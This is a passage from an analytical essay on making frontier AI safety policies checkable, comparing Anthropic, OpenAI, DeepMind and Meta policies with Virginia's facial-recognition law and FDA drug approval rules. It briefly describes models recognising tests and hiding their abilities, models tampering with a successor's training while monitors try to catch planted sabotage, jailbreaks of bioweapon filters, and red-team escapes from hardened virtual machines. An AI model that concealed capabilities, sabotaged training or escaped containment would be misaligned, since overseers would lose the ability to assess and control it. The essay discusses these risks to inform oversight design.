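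The waiting period is the easiest of the three to check, because an evaluator with access to the company's records would need only the dates when training ended and research use began. Critics of the waiting period mostly object that it is too short. Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first for models with significantly greater capabilities, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted.

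In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used a forecasting model to estimate how much time each measure would gain. Lifland gives medians with wide uncertainty and assumes that the waiting periods apply throughout the period of rapid AI progress.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
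|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A restriction's stated length can therefore be a poor guide to its effect. A drafter who wants to delay dangerous capabilities by a certain amount should ask for an estimate of the actual delay before choosing an end date.

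Lifland welcomes the waiting period but believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, probably under an agreement with China. Amodei disagrees, calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and maintaining that it is possible to build AI safely. He also promises, of Anthropic's own work, that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A change in the company's beliefs would trigger that larger pause, but Amodei does not say what evidence would change them.

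Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the level of safety that Anthropic is aiming for "still woefully inadequate". A published pass mark would not win Mowshowitz over, but it would give the two sides a particular number to argue about and let both check in January whether Anthropic had reached it.

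## Turning safeguard language into measurable conditions in frontier safety policies

In a frontier safety policy, a developer of the most capable AI models explains how it will manage severe risks. The policy usually includes capability-threshold commitments. Reaching the threshold triggers a restriction, so the description of the required safeguards has to serve as the exit criterion. If that description is only "adequate safeguards", nobody outside the company can tell when the restriction should end.

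### From a word to a test

A drafter replaces a word such as "adequate" by naming the harm that the safeguards should prevent, choosing a proxy for safety that testers can count, setting a pass mark, and recording what the proxy misses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) recommends a similar structure, which pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable sign that the safeguards work. When the danger measure reaches its threshold, the safeguard measure must reach its own, and the developer must explain why that pairing keeps the risk below a stated maximum.

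A drafter might narrow "adequate protection against misuse" to one harm, such as a person with an undergraduate science degree using the model to make a biological weapon. Nobody can measure how often that would happen or wants to wait for a case, so testers can instead measure how often skilled attackers find a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The drafter can then choose how many hours of attack the safeguards must withstand.

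The table applies these steps to three phrases from Anthropic's policy. The pass marks are invented.

| Phrase | Harm | Proxy measure | Pass mark | What the proxy misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent" (2026) | A small team gets a model's help in making a biological weapon | Jailbreaks that outside experts find | None that works on more than 2 of 10 test questions after 2,000 hours | Stolen weights, which a thief can run without filters |
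| "Highly protected against non-state attackers" (2025) | A criminal group steals the weights | Attempts by a hired intrusion team to copy a dummy file stored like the weights | No copy leaves the network in 90 days | Bribed employees, and software flaws that come to light later |
| AI systems "will not carry out sabotage" (2026) | A model tampers with the training of its successor | Share of planted sabotage attempts that monitors catch | At least 990 of 1,000 | Sabotage of a kind that nobody thought to plant |

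For each gap in the last column, the drafter needs to either add another condition or explicitly accept the risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap, where an internal setting switched off both blocking and logging, so even a perfect score for the filters would have given no information about those chats.

### Anthropic's move from fixed tests to strong arguments

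Anthropic took several of these steps in 2023 and has since reversed some of them. Anthropic (2023) built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI safety levels, modeled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Its models were then at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it succeeded on 50% of a specified set of tasks testing for early signs of self-replication, or if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophe from deliberate misuse. Only the replication threshold had a measure and a cutoff, although Anthropic was developing tests for misuse with biosecurity experts.

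The policy also committed Anthropic to evaluating a model every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic aimed to set the warning threshold low enough that a model reaching it would still need about six times as much effective compute to develop dangerous capabilities. If a model with effective compute *C* falls just short of the threshold, the next test comes by 4*C*, while dangerous capabilities should appear at about 6*C*, so training should not reach them between tests.

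If a model set off the alarm before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. The condition for resuming depended on what it found:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic had to write new tests and update the policy before continuing.
- If the model was close to the next level, Anthropic had to define that level and put its containment measures, mainly protections against theft, in place.
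- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic had to lock down the weights immediately while executives considered deleting them.

To release a level 3 model, a developer also had to show that world-class experts could attack its safeguards, probably for at least many dozens of hours per topic, without extracting information that "significantly enables catastrophic misuse". This requirement specified the kind of tester and roughly how much testing was needed, but the word "significantly" left the threshold for passing unclear.

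A footnote also allowed a model to move down a level if society's defenses against the threat improved, but not merely because other companies' models had become equally dangerous. Few policies give any condition for loosening safeguards on a model that has kept its abilities, and this footnote included no test for whether its condition had been met.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the prespecified tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It also replaced much of the detail about controls with standards for what the controls should achieve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still tied each threshold to a named security or deployment standard. By default, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

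Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a February rewrite of the policy, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and dropped the earlier unconditional commitment to pause. Under the recommendations, a developer would mostly need to make "a strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps this approach, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on December 2.

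| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Anthropic judges a threshold | Prespecified tests for some abilities, others still in development | A case that the model is far enough below | Its own determination under a written definition |
| What safeguards a threshold calls for | Listed controls and an expert attack test | A security or deployment standard, sometimes with an affirmative case | A strong argument that the risk is contained, as a recommendation to the industry |
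| When it reassesses | Every 4× in effective compute and every 3 months | After 4× in effective compute or 6 months of other improvements | A risk report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for some new models |

Some of Anthropic's own plans in version 3.4 are easier to check than its recommendations. For example, it promises to keep its misuse filters at least as robust as its initial "Constitutional Classifiers". An evaluator could attack the old and new filters with the same methods and compare the results. But Anthropic would still be keeping this promise if a new attack defeated both equally.

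### Why Anthropic gave up fixed tests, and what it cost

Anthropic said it made the 2024 change because predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required, and because the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. It also said the three-month schedule had led teams to test frequently instead of improving their methods. In 2026, the company added that lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid".

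Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy, which Anthropic (2026) still publishes in its log of changes, gives some evidence for this. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, Anthropic did not design its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not predict it with confidence. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

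The late tests and the missing buffer need different fixes. Anyone can count days, so a drafter could keep the deadline and add a two-week grace period. Nobody could measure the buffer reliably, so keeping it would have given false reassurance. Anthropic extended the test interval to six months and dropped the specific buffer. Its good reasons for dropping the buffer don't justify removing numbers that testers can measure.

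A more serious argument for flexibility is that capable models may recognize tests and behave differently during them. A fixed test would then reward a model for hiding what it can do, while an argument about safety could address evidence of deception.

But a "strong argument" is safeguard language, since Anthropic sets no test for how strong it must be. Anthropic concedes in the policy that one developer's view of good risk assessment may be "very different from another's". It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, and it hopes the recommendations will become more specific over time.

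Anthropic met the same difficulty in February 2026, when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work but said that ruling this out now required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Under version 2.2 of its policy, the company could rule out the threshold by showing that a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, but that simple check was evidently no longer enough.

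A drafter can require both fixed tests and a broader argument for release. A model that fails any listed test stays restricted, however strong the argument. If it passes them all, the decision-maker must still accept the argument before the model can be released. Outsiders could then check at least the part of the decision based on tests, and a company could add a test without rewriting the rest of the policy.

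### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic's most detailed attempt to define a future capability concerns AI that automates AI research. Such a system could speed up the arrival of every other danger in the policy. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers this level of automation plausible as soon as early 2027. If the company concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, and the public version of a risk report on that model leaves out important information, it must obtain an outside review of the report.

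In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity. These differ because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. In April, Anthropic chose the first meaning and gave two ways to cross the threshold.

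The first, substitution, would require Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. If those employees cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), the models could cost up to $5 billion.

The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires double the previous rate of progress and a plausible case that automation caused much of the increase. Anthropic gives an example in which a year's computing power grows threefold and the efficiency of training methods also improves threefold. Together they produce a ninefold effective scale-up, as if the company had used nine times as much computing power with the old methods. Double the rate means two years of such progress in one year, so the gains multiply:

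9 × 9 = 81.

The threshold in this example is therefore 81-fold growth in a year. Someone who doubled the annual multiplier instead would get 18 and raise the alarm much too early.

The April wording compared actual progress with the progress Anthropic would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research. Under that comparison, the threshold could be crossed even if progress was no faster than before. For example, progress might have run at ninefold a year for several model generations, but would now slow to threefold without AI's help, perhaps because chips had become scarce. If AI kept it at ninefold, the rate would be double the expected one, because each year would bring two years of expected progress (3 × 3 = 9).

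Anthropic changed the threshold in July to rule out that result. Progress must now also be double the fastest rate Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions. In the example, that means 81-fold growth, so a steady ninefold rate would no longer count. Anthropic reasoned that if other factors kept slowing progress, AI's contribution might keep the trend steady instead of accelerating it. The threshold also now requires that greater acceleration "seems likely", whereas before it was enough that the trend "could lead" to it. The threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, but Anthropic acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

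The July version makes it easier to rule out that the threshold has been crossed, because an evaluator with access to Anthropic's training records could show that observed progress fell short of 81-fold. Confirming that it had been crossed would also require estimating how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. Even measured efficiency depends on which tasks and training methods the evaluator compares. The revision also makes the acceleration threshold harder to reach, since a company whose models did most of its research might remain below it if progress stayed steady.

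Timing is another weakness. If Anthropic waits to observe a doubled rate over a full year, its models will have made two years' worth of progress by then. The wording allows Anthropic to act when it "expects" the doubling, but the condition then depends on a forecast rather than a measurement.

The substitution route also needs a test, because Anthropic will not remove its researchers to see whether models can replace them, and models that could do 95% of the work might speed up research greatly without replacing everyone. A checkable test could have an outside evaluator draw 50 recent research projects at random and have the models repeat them from the original brief. The threshold would be crossed if reviewers who did not know who had done the work judged at least 45 of the models' results as good as the originals, at no more than five times the cost. This would not measure skill at choosing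 projects, so the drafter would need a separate test for that.

The default has also changed. Under version 2.2, Anthropic treated a threshold as crossed if it could not show otherwise. It now counts the automated-research threshold as met "if we determine" that one of the two conditions holds. Read literally, the new wording means that inconclusive evidence, which used to bring stronger safeguards into force, now leaves the threshold uncrossed.

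### How other developers word a halt and a restart

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached it. Given suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. "Many" and "well-protected" are open to interpretation, but an evaluator could make the definition testable by listing the systems and counting successful attacks.

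The condition for resuming development is harder to test. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI would write that standard itself. Outsiders could check whether it had published one, but they had no earlier standard to compare it with.

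In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described stronger containment, including offline environments, under which the company was resuming frontier training. OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack the new barriers, and the attacks exposed flaws that included escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Such tests are worth running because they find these flaws, but an exit criterion would also need to state how long the repaired barriers must withstand further attack before training resumes.

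Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in February 2025, allowed the release of a model at a critical capability level only if a corporate governance body found the safety case adequate. The framework made clear who would decide but set no threshold for "adequate". Under Meta's framework of the same month, the company would stop developing a model at its critical risk level, and would not release one at its high level until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. The order of decisions was clear, but the boundary between high and moderate depended on whether a model gave "significant" help toward a catastrophe, so Meta and its critics could disagree about the same test result.

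### What SaferAI found in twelve policies

Stelling and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI assessed twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement for each company on each criterion.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its competitors on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

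| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The last row matters most to someone writing a pass mark, because it covers how much risk a company will accept and how it measures that risk. The best existing practices reached only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The 39% maximum gives some support to Anthropic's claim that the science of testing is immature, but it doesn't excuse weak governance provisions, because much better examples of those already exist.

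Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major decisions, including whether to pause development. These phrases weaken an exit criterion even if it includes a good numerical threshold. A company that promises only that it "may consider" pausing after a failed test can continue anyway, so no result can show that it broke its promise.

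The percentages measure how much a company has written down, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ. They also acknowledge that they scored the presence of commitments, not their quality, and that scoring involves subjective judgment. SaferAI drew its criteria from a risk management framework that some of its researchers had helped write, and a company might reasonably reject parts of that framework. The study dates from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, so the 34% does not describe the policy now in force.

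### A red-teaming goal with a score

Anthropic's 2026 policy moved some specific promises into its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. One concerned red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal in February to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters. By January 1, 2027, the method was to match or exceed the combined ability of all participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws. A company report would assess whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate than our bug bounty findings".

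Anthropic declared the goal complete in October 2026. It had compared an automated system with bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11, using eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter generation, and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

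This is much closer to a checkable criterion than the goal's title, "world-class internal red-teaming". Bounty participants have a financial reason to try hard, so they are a demanding comparison. Because the questions and filters are fixed, an outside evaluator could also repeat the test if Anthropic granted access.

Anthropic wrote the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself. Its announcement covers only the biological filters, although the goal also mentioned chemical weapons. In it, Anthropic does not explain how it decided which of two jailbreaks was better, but promises a fuller account later. Comparing the system with the best human submission may also understate the participants' collective ability. If 20 participants each found a different weakness, one excellent automated attack could beat every submission without finding all 20.

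The result also measures how well Anthropic can attack its filters rather than how well the filters resist attack. A better attacker may reveal that the filters are weaker than the company thought. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the company's pause on general releases, which Anthropic disclosed six weeks after announcing the goal complete. The two announcements are consistent, so a drafter who wants to end a release pause needs a second criterion, such as the improved red-teaming system failing to find a serious jailbreak within a set number of hours.

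Other entries in the roadmap lack such a score, so an outsider could dispute whether they were met. Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of a project to prototype highly secure research environments, although it had given less attention to physical security controls. It also aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. Replacing "a strong majority" with "at least 40 of these 50 improvements, including the six marked essential" (these numbers are also invented) would make the required number clear without publishing details that help attackers.

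### Virginia's 98% rule

In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without specific authorization from the legislature. A 2022 law let them use it again, under conditions that included a numerical threshold. The software had to have achieved at least 98% true positives on one or more relevant datasets in a test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that evaluates such software. A true positive here means finding the right person when that person's photograph is in the database.

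Police and their critics can look up the same NIST report and see whether the software reached 98%. NIST runs the test, not the vendor, and was already testing facial recognition before Virginia needed the result. Frontier AI developers have no equally established public test for sabotage or help with biological weapons.

But the 98% rule doesn't address a central danger to the public, that software will point police to the wrong person. Suppose officers run 1,000 searches and the person they want is in the database in 600 of them. Software that performs as it did in the test would find the right person about 588 times. In the other 400 searches, any match is wrong, and the true-positive rate doesn't limit how many innocent people the software suggests. A vendor can often raise the true-positive rate by accepting weaker matches, but this also increases false matches. The pass mark should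 therefore include a maximum false-positive rate at the same setting.

Laboratory accuracy also depends on the photographs. The words "one or more" let a product qualify on its best relevant dataset, and street cameras produce darker, blurrier pictures than booking photographs. In 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software linked him to a poor-quality surveillance image. Better software might have prevented the mistake, but so might officers who treated the match as a lead instead of an identification, and a test of the algorithm alone can't show how police will use a match.

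The same Virginia provision requires "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender. It gives no number for "minimal", so the two sides could agree on every group's error rate and still disagree about whether the software complied. The legislature could have set a maximum ratio between the highest and lowest error rates.

### When a company's own promises carry fines

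Policy wording used to matter mainly to a company's reputation. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (GovAI), frontier safety policies have become a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use internally. Stelling and colleagues report that under the law a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

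Fines for violating a safety framework make precise wording more useful to regulators and riskier for companies. If Anthropic had included its 2023 testing schedule in a framework under SB 53, finishing three days late could have been evidence of a violation. Proving that an argument was not "strong" would be much harder. Companies therefore have a reason to replace numbers with adjectives, even when they intend to keep their promises. Fines of $1 million are small for the largest developers, but their lawyers may still advise against wording that makes a violation easy to prove.

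Breaking a voluntary policy doesn't automatically violate SB 53. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in separate compliance documents when the law's definitions differ from its own. Anyone deciding whether a court could enforce a promise first has to find out which document contains it.

SB 53 also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can then see when a company removes a number from its framework, but the company is still free to remove it. A legislature that wants checkable promises could require each commitment to include a measure and a pass mark, or an explanation of why none is possible yet. It could also allow short grace periods and reserve the largest fines for serious or concealed breaches. A company could then promise a test every three months with less risk of a large fine for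 occasionally finishing a few days late.

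## Fixing the evidence before results are known, as drug approval does

In the United States, nobody may sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. This ban is a precautionary restriction that applies by default, and approval lifts it. Drug companies, like AI developers, can gain or lose billions of dollars depending on the outcome. Over decades, they have learned how to satisfy the criterion for approval, and regulators have had time to find out where it fails.

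### From first trial to decision

A company that wants to test a drug in people files an investigational new drug application, which describes its animal studies, its manufacturing and the planned trial. Testing can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency blocks the trial. When the company later asks to sell the drug, the ban on selling it stays in place until the FDA approves the drug. Someone drafting an AI restriction can likewise choose one default rule for small, supervised tests and another for general release.

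Trials usually run in three phases. In phase 1, researchers typically give the drug to 20 to 80 people to look for side effects and find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they test whether it seems to work in up to a few hundred patients, and in phase 3 they compare it with a placebo or another treatment in hundreds or thousands. In their final decision, regulators give the most weight to what they call pivotal trials.

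Before a pivotal trial, the company writes a protocol that names the primary endpoint (the main outcome) and the analysis that will decide whether the drug passed. Without that commitment, a company could measure many outcomes and report the best one. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing on any one outcome, and a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that it passes on at least one is

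1 − 0.975<sup>20</sup> ≈ 40%.

An AI developer that runs 20 safety evaluations and chooses afterwards which ones count has the same advantage.

After the trials, the company applies for permission to sell the drug. The FDA either approves it or sends a "complete response letter" listing the deficiencies, which the company can fix before applying again. According to preliminary FDA figures, the agency approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones filed in fiscal 2024 in the first round of review. Over a decade, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank, the agency issued 157 complete response letters for novel drugs and approved just under 56 novel drugs a year. Companies abandon many drugs after poor results in earlier phases, so these approval rates don't show that the test is easy. In 2025, the FDA began publishing complete response letters, most of which it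 had kept confidential, so outsiders can now compare its reasons across companies.

### What "substantial evidence" requires

A drug's maker must provide "substantial evidence" that it works. The law attaches requirements to this phrase, which would otherwise be safeguard language. According to the FDA's draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, and such experts must be able to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug has the claimed effect. FDA regulations list what makes a trial well controlled, including a valid comparison group, measures to reduce bias and a reliable way to assess patients' responses.

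Anyone can check whether a trial assigned patients at random, but it is easier to dispute whether experts could fairly reach a conclusion. The FDA must also decide whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, so a drug can pass its trial and still not be approved.

The number of trials used to be easy to check. The FDA generally interpreted the law as requiring two, until Congress allowed one trial plus confirmatory evidence in 1997. Practice changed well before official policy did. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 approvals most often relied on one study. Conti (2025), in *The majority of novel drugs approved by FDA rely on evidence*, reported that 66% of the new drugs the FDA's drug center approved in 2024 relied on a single trial.

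In February 2026, Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, a senior official, announced in a medical journal that one pivotal trial would be the default. BioPharma Dive reported that they called the old standard the "two-trial dogma". The draft guidance followed in June. It is not binding, and the FDA took comments until September 22.

The draft describes two ways to rely on one trial. In the first, the trial comes with strong confirmatory evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. In the second, the trial itself is "highly persuasive", and early-phase data can serve as confirmation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that this could shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial. It also lists as an open question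 when a trial counts as highly persuasive.

A little arithmetic shows what a second trial adds. Let *q* be the probability, before any trial, that a drug works. Let *a* be the chance that a useless drug passes a trial, and *w* the chance that a working drug passes. Among drugs that pass one trial, the share that don't work is

*a*(1 − *q*) / (*a*(1 − *q*) + *wq*).

For two independent trials, *a* and *w* are each squared. The table sets *a* at the customary 2.5% and assumes that *w* is 90%.

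| Chance that the drug works, before testing | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |

Requiring a second trial also screens out more working drugs, since only 81% of them would pass both. The FDA acknowledges in the draft that the customary 2.5% level may be too lenient for a single trial when there is little prior reason to expect success. It may accept a looser level in other cases, such as when a serious disease has no treatment. In the notice announcing the draft, the FDA justified this flexibility by citing the risk of rejecting or delaying an effective therapy, which is the same kind of harm as keeping a restriction needlessly.

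This change resembles Anthropic's move from fixed tests to strong arguments, and it makes the general standard harder for outsiders to check. But the FDA still expects each company to specify its primary analysis in advance and to discuss its approach with the agency before the single trial starts. A drafter can likewise set a broad standard for the whole industry and a fixed test for each product.

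### A written agreement before the trial

A policy can change before a company finishes a trial. Makary has left the FDA, and *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported another change of leadership on December 1. A company that spends years on a trial wants assurance that the next official will accept the trial's design.

A special protocol assessment lets a drug company and the FDA agree on a trial's design, size and analysis before the trial begins. The company sends the FDA a protocol with specific questions, and the agency aims to answer within 45 days. If they agree, they record the agreement in writing. Once the trial has begun, the FDA can depart from the agreement only if the company consents in writing, or if the director of the reviewing division finds that a substantial scientific issue essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness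 has emerged since the trial started. The agreement doesn't guarantee approval, since the drug may fail the agreed test or turn out to be unsafe.

The FDA used this exception in October 2013 to rescind its agreement with Amarin, the maker of a purified fish-oil drug called Vascepa. Amarin's trial under the agreement had shown that the drug lowered triglycerides, a type of blood fat, in patients already taking statins. But trials of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevents heart attacks and strokes. Amarin appealed and lost. In 2018, a trial with 8,179 patients found that the drug reduced major cardiovascular events by 25%, and the FDA approved it for that purpose in December 2019. Researchers still argue over whether the mineral oil in the placebo exaggerated the benefit.

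The FDA had a good reason to distrust the proxy, but its decision may have kept a useful drug from many patients for six years. An AI regulator would need a similar exception to evidence requirements fixed in advance. If researchers discovered halfway through a test that models could recognize it, the regulator should not have to accept a pass. The drafter can keep the exception narrow by requiring new evidence, a written explanation and a chance to repair the test. Without those limits, a regulator could cite "new science" to reject any result it disliked.

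### The clinical hold

The closest match to an AI pause is the clinical hold, an FDA order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one in progress. During a hold on an ongoing trial, no new participants may receive the drug, and patients already taking it should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The company can usually continue laboratory and animal studies to produce the missing evidence.

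The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) limits the FDA's grounds for putting a drug trial on hold. For a phase 1 trial, the grounds include an "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", unqualified investigators, misleading information for investigators, and too little information to assess the risks. The FDA can halt a phase 2 or 3 trial for the same reasons, or because the plan is "clearly deficient in design". Unless patients face immediate and serious risk, the agency must try to resolve the problem with the company before ordering a hold.

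The FDA can impose a hold by telephone, but must explain its basis in writing within 30 days. To end the hold, the company submits a complete response to the issues the agency raised and asks in writing for the hold to be lifted. The FDA then has 30 calendar days to lift or maintain the hold and give its reasons. Congress wrote that deadline into law, as the FDA noted when it amended the regulation in 1998. The table compares the procedure with the nine parts of a checkable criterion.

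| Part | Clinical hold |
|---|---|
| Restricted act | Giving the drug to people in the trials that the order names |
| Hazard | One of the grounds in the regulation, explained in writing |
| Measure, pass mark and amount of evidence | Vary with the deficiencies in the FDA's letter |
| Tester | The company |
| Decider | Usually the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug |
| Deadline | 30 calendar days after a complete response |
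| Default rule | The hold stays until the FDA lifts it |

The exit from a hold is therefore easier to check when the letter is specific. One example of grounds for a hold in FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, a web page for companies, is a plan to dose all participants at once when the drug might cause an unpredictable acute reaction. The company can fix this by staggering the doses, and anyone can read the new schedule to confirm the change. A letter that asked for "better safety monitoring" would not tell the company what to change. The regulation also lets the FDA lift a hold if the company "otherwise satisfies the agency", which allows for unforeseen solutions but gives outsiders nothing to measure.

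Another weakness is that the 30-day clock starts only when the response is complete, and the two sides may disagree about whether it is. A version for AI could give the regulator, say, five working days to list any missing items, and count the response as complete if it lists none.

In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's drug center received 1,410 initial applications to test drugs in people and put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold within the first 30 days. Manufacturing problems were the most common reason for a hold. More than half of the 125 applications became active within a year. By 2023, holds on drugs had reached a 12-year high, while those on gene and cell therapies were declining, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023).

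There is less evidence on how long holds last. Of 33 publicly announced holds on cell and gene therapies between 2020 and 2022, the FDA had lifted about 80% by the end of one study, after an average of 6.2 months. That average leaves out holds still in force, so it understates how long a company should expect to wait. A hold can also continue because the company gives up on the drug. If all the trials under an application remain on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive, which separates abandoned projects from ongoing disputes.

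Short reply deadlines don't prevent unnecessary holds. In March 2023, two members of Congress complained to the FDA's center for biological products that it seemed to be halting some trials over issues it could have settled by talking to the companies. In June 2026, the FDA (2026) proposed a pilot program in which companies would work with research institutions and submit applications in pieces, partly to minimize the need for holds.

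### When a proxy misleads

It can take years to learn whether a drug helps patients live longer. Since 1992, the accelerated approval pathway has let the FDA approve drugs based on a surrogate endpoint, a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, tumor shrinkage may be used in place of longer survival. The company then has to confirm the benefit in a further trial.

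A proxy can improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with those heartbeats were more likely to die. In a placebo-controlled trial, two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, more than doubled the death rate. Of the 755 patients taking them, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

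Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how slowly a regulator can reverse a provisional approval. The FDA approved it in 2011 based on a trial of 463 women, in which about 37% of those who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, against 55% on placebo. Later birth was a proxy for healthier babies. In 2019, the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found that the drug did not improve newborns' health. It also did not reproduce the earlier reduction in early births (11.0% of women on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, against 11.5% on placebo), so the poor proxy was not the only problem.

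The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020, and the manufacturer contested the proposal. After a hearing two years later, advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. The drug stayed on sale until the FDA withdrew approval in April 2023, four years after it failed the test meant to confirm its value.

In December 2022, Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval:

- The FDA can require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug.
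- By the date of approval, it must specify the conditions for any confirmatory trial it requires, which may include enrollment targets and a completion date.
- The company must report on its progress about every six months.
- The FDA can use a faster withdrawal procedure if the company does not carry out the trial diligently or the trial fails to confirm the benefit.

These rules still leave the FDA to judge whether to start withdrawal. They also cover only accelerated approvals, though companies often use proxies outside that pathway. Over the past two decades, most approvals of adult cancer drugs were regular approvals for expanded uses that relied on surrogate endpoints, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*.

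An AI regulator that accepts a proxy could make permission provisional in the same way. It might let a developer release a model after the model's filters have withstood a month of expert attacks, provided that a six-month program of monitoring and further attacks has already begun. But the regulator must be able to revoke permission in practice, and released weights can't be recalled. A proxy that might justify access to a model on the company's own servers could therefore be too weak to justify releasing the weights.

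### When the decider departs from the plan

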